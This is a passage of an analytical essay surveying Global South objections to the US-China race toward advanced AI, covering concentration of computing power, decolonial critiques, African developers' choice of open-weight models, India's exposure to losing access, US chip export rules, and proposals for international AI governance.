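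Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He thinks a company could set the same good example from second place. This is plausible for hiring, since researchers might join a slightly slower company they trusted, but less plausible if a company needs the best models to find out what can go wrong with them. Setting a good example is a reason to stay close to the front, but it is a reason to be first only if rivals wouldn't copy a company in second place.

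## Objections from commentators in the Global South

Kenyans and Brazilians have almost no influence over whether anyone builds a superintelligence, but one that nobody could control would endanger them as much as it would Americans. Vashistha (2026), who leads the Cornell Global AI Initiative in the United States, objects in the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how the two leading powers build, test and govern AI.

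Vashistha thinks the billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in what AI is for and whose needs it serves. AI is entering their schools, hospitals and government offices, but according to Newsroom America's summary of his argument, *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), people elsewhere mostly set the safety standards, decide whose values the models reflect and choose which languages the models support.

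This resembles the all-affected principle, but it doesn't require a worldwide election. A Ugandan hospital might ask only that developers test a medical chatbot in Luganda before it advises patients. The objection applies to both powers.

### How much of AI is in two countries

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where the world's AI chips have gone, using customs records and data on domestic production. Vashistha cites its figures, along with estimates of data-centre electricity from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and a study of leading researchers by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

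| Share of the world total | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| New AI computing power, 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Data-centre electricity, 2024 | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Where leading AI researchers work, 2025 group | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Per person, the United States received more than 70 times as much new computing power as the countries in the last column. That column includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so poorer countries' share is even smaller. Europe alone used about 15% of data-centre electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), which leaves about 15% for all the other countries in the column. The American share of new computing power also seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, quotes yearly figures from Epoch AI that rise from 60–63% in 2022–2024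 to 78% in the first half of 2026.

These figures show where the chips are, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that location doesn't necessarily determine who uses them. A company in Lagos can rent chips in Virginia over the internet. But the owner decides whether to keep renting them out, and ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

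The figures for researchers are based on people who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, Ma and Yang tracked 10,280 of the 25,677 authors in 2025 and relied on their detailed public profiles. Researchers without such profiles could easily be more common in some countries than in others.

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the 2022 shares of top AI researchers as 46.4% for the United States and 27.1% for China. Together the two countries employed about 74% of these researchers in 2022 and 75% in 2025. China gained a great deal on the United States over that period, but the combined share of all other countries barely changed. India has the most trouble keeping its researchers. Of the 411 in the 2025 group who took their first degree there, only about 10%, or roughly 40 people,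 still work in India.

### An older pattern of extraction

Vashistha is mostly concerned with who makes decisions now, while writers on decolonial AI think the present arrangement continues a much older one. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, draws on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that the hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge that empires created outlasted the empires themselves. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company, so this criticism came partly from inside the industry.

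One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in Britain and the United States. They consider this beta-testing, in which a company tests a risky product on people whose laws protect them least. Another example is poorly paid data labelling. TIME reported in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material.

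Michael Kwet, in *Digital Colonialism* (2019), argues that American companies dominate the Global South through their control of software, hardware and networks, much as colonial powers once did through railways. The Mexico-based scholar Paola Ricaurte argued the same year that turning people's lives into data also imposes one way of knowing on communities that have others. Lawyers Hub, in a report described in Vellum's Kenyan article *The AI Scramble*, compares the spread of AI to the colonial scramble for Africa. The continent supplies data, labour and customers but has little part in writing the rules.

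The comparison with colonialism fits labour and rule-making better than it fits data, because a Swahili news archive is still there after a company copies it, unlike copper that has been mined and shipped abroad. No army forces Kenyans to label text or their government to sign contracts, although people with few other choices can still get a bad bargain. Many Africans are also optimistic about AI. Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026) describes views ranging from hopes of leapfrogging older technologies to fears of a new extraction economy. Toyin Falola Network's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Africa* praises AI systems that manage water in Senegal but warns that colonial tendencies could return "under the mask of algorithms".

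This history gives other countries a reason to doubt promises they can't enforce, though it doesn't show that the United States would mistreat them if it had superintelligence. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI may be generous, but European empires also said their rule would benefit the people under it.

### Choosing a model by cost and control

Jane Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that when many African developers pick a model, they care about affordability, access and agency (what they are free to do with the model), and aren't choosing between democracy and autocracy. Munga is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jane Munga*, used to advise the Kenyan government.

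Most leading American companies keep their models' weights private and charge for online access. Chinese companies more often publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it without paying for each use. Munga reports that developers had made more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 of Google's models. These counts show that Qwen is popular with developers, but a derivative can be a minor variation that nobody uses.

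Her best example is Sunflower, a language model for Ugandan languages. Its developer built it on Qwen, then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could work on phones. They could learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. Neither choice reflected a preference for a form of government, and Americans would be wrong to treat Qwen's popularity as a sign that Africans are siding with Beijing.

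Munga objects more to how Washington competes than to the fact that it does. She thinks many developers would use American models if those models suited them better, so her argument supports more open American AI, not an end to the rivalry. Her argument is also about ordinary AI. A free copy of Qwen is very useful to a translator in Kampala, but it wouldn't protect her from a country with a decisive strategic advantage. If superintelligence is possible, Munga's objection becomes less important, while Vashistha's complaint that most people have no say becomes more serious.

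### India and the risk of losing access

The final declaration of the international AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 used "democratic" in another sense. It mentioned a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning wider access to the technology. In this sense, an AI model is democratic if poor countries can afford to use it, whoever owns it.

Lakshmee Sharma and Munga saw the summit as a chance to try new models of cooperation. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that a handful of countries or a few billionaires must not decide AI's future. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. India took part in the summit's talk of sharing, but the same month it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains.

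Indian commentators became warier in June 2026, when Washington briefly cut off foreign access to the best American models. Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* concludes that access is becoming an instrument of power. The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities* advises India to keep Chinese models out of government systems and critical infrastructure, and to avoid depending too heavily on American ones.

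Even a small annual risk of losing access becomes substantial over several years. If a hospital system relied on a foreign model and faced a 10% chance each year of being cut off, it would have about a 41% chance of losing access within five years. A weaker model that the hospital system could keep might then be the better choice.

Export controls on chips raise the same problem. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, as ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without the US permission that a Brazilian bank would need.

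The rule is meant to stop chips from reaching China, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that some do. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American courts can also punish an American buyer more easily than a Brazilian one. Still, the rule gives American companies an advantage over local ones in five countries. At least two of these, Brazil and Indonesia, are democracies, and neither had a vote on the rule.

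### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Columnists and professors don't necessarily speak for the public. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 adults outside the United States. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. A median of 55% trusted their own country to do so, and in India the figure was 89%.

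The Pew survey is decent evidence against the idea that people abroad mostly want America to decide for them, and slightly better evidence against the idea that they want China to lead. But Pew asked about regulation, not about who should build superintelligence, and someone might trust the EU to write rules without wanting it to run an army. Most of the 25 countries surveyed are rich, although they include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. China was not included. The median also counts India and Greece equally, although India has more than 100 times as many people.

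A larger 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Roughly three-quarters thought AI needed international laws. Online surveys like this one tend to reach younger, better-educated and more urban people in poorer countries, so the results probably describe Nairobi better than rural Kenya. Neither survey shows how much safety or growth people would give up for a say.

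### "AI for all" and China's own interests

China offers the South much of what these critics want, at least on paper. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. India was not among them. Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the ceremony. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries.

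The organisation includes Brazil, a democracy, so it isn't simply a club of autocracies. Its stated aim, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), is to "bring benefits to all humanity". OpenAI describes its mission in nearly the same words, and the Chinese version deserves as much suspicion as OpenAI's.

China gains from the policy. Its companies are short of advanced chips and usually a few months behind, so publishing their models is a good way to win users who would otherwise pay American companies. Hosting the organisation's headquarters in Shanghai also helps Beijing shape international rules. China would probably still release cheap models, host the organisation and invite foreign officials to training courses if its only aim were national power.

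The offer is also modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, which is seven or eight a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN.

Open weights are the best evidence that other countries would gain something lasting. Once a Kenyan university has downloaded a model, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can take it back. But there is no guarantee that the next model will be released the same way. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to some of the country's most advanced models, though they had announced no decision. If China took the lead and then stopped publishing its best models, "AI for all" would seem to have been little more than a strategy for catching up.

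"All" also has limits inside China. According to The Indian Express, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, lists the danger to "political security", meaning the Party's hold on power, first among AI risks. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese companies, like American ones, have also engaged in extraction abroad. In 2018 CloudWalk agreed to supply Zimbabwe with facial recognition, and reports at the time said the company would receive images of Zimbabweans to make its software better at recognising dark skin.

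Some of the warmest praise for China's approach comes from two writers. In an article on allAfrica, Elijah Mwangi says that China's position "deserves greater international attention" and recommends that the United States engage with it. His byline identifies him only as a scholar based in Nairobi and names no institution. He relies largely on Xi's speeches and official documents, and mentions no drawbacks. An executive editor of the Indian news site EastMojo contrasts China's "AI for All" with a West he accuses of envy. His article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, and he calls his view of AI's benefits an observation, "not a definitive verdict backed by data".

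Neither fact makes the two writers wrong, and they are right that free, adaptable models help people with little money. But the EastMojo editor praises China's content rules for coming early and doesn't mention the political censorship they require, though a journalist would normally notice it.

### Whether access is enough

Defenders of American leadership can reply that the United States and its allies also supply the South with models and money. Sunflower's developer moved to an American model. Google said in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion in an AI hub in southern India, and Microsoft promised India $17.5 billion two months later. OpenAI's partnership programme began with a rich Gulf monarchy but is open to other countries. American companies do these things mainly for profit, but the data centres are just as useful.

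A stronger reply is that most Southern governments seem to want access to AI more than a veto over it. The African Union's continental strategy calls for an "Africa-centric, development-oriented and inclusive approach", according to *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*. The article suggests other regions can learn from Africa how to benefit from the great powers' rivalry. A government that can play suppliers off against each other may even prefer the rivalry to an agreement between the United States and China.

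This is probably right about what many governments are asking for. But nobody has offered them a veto, so their requests don't show whether they would take one. They may be asking only for what they think they can get. The governments also don't always speak for their citizens, and several that signed China's agreement hold no free elections.

Access is also less secure when a country has no say over it, as India found in June. Having access does not reduce the dangers of the AI race itself.

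Close alignment with Washington doesn't guarantee a country a large share of AI computing power. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, according to Carnegie Endowment researchers. If longstanding American allies have so little, a poorer country that joined Amodei's entente would depend heavily on the coalition's goodwill.

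### What they would build instead

None of these commentators proposes a Manhattan Project to build AGI in the Global South. Mint's *Fend off doom*, an Indian editorial, calls for an international AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It suggests that India use its 2026 presidency of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to start the talks. BRICS leaders had already called in 2025 for the UN to lead on AI governance, and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had warned that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. At the BRICS summit in September 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed an open-source community and training programmes, which would help with access but wouldn't create a regulator.

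Hindustan Times points out that AI models would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Southern governments have also complained for decades that the nuclear system let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their bombs while almost everyone else promised not to build any. An AI regulator that let the United States and China keep their most powerful systems and stopped everyone else from building them would make the present inequality official. It would do better if the leading powers had to accept inspections first.

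Other proposals are national or regional. Tombe's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) argues that global governance won't be enough, and that Africa needs stronger regional and national rules as well as cooperation among Southern countries. Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) draws on India and the UAE to argue that few countries can be fully self-sufficient in AI, but that this doesn't force them to depend on the United States or China. Golok Kumar Simili, a former technology chief at India's foreign ministry, says in Debroy's *AI World Order Should Move Past US-China Binary* (2026) that countries need several sources of computing power and energy. Chile's national AI centre has led work with partners across the region on Latam-GPT, a language model trained on Latin American material.

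Mohamed, Png and Isaac ask AI researchers in rich countries to learn from the people their systems affect, instead of treating them only as people to help. More computing power cannot meet this request. It is hard to check whether a company that endorses the request is acting on it, but the company could make it concrete by giving a panel of Kenyan doctors the power to delay a medical model's release in Kenya.

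These measures would reduce countries' dependence on the two powers, but they wouldn't stop either from building superintelligence. To do that, poorer countries would need bargaining power. Hindustan Times attributes the European Union's influence over AI to its large market and its laws, since it controls little of the most advanced technology. The African Union's 55 members have about 1.5 billion people. Common conditions for selling AI in Africa would give them far more leverage than any has alone, though some would be tempted to accept a better offer from the United States or China.
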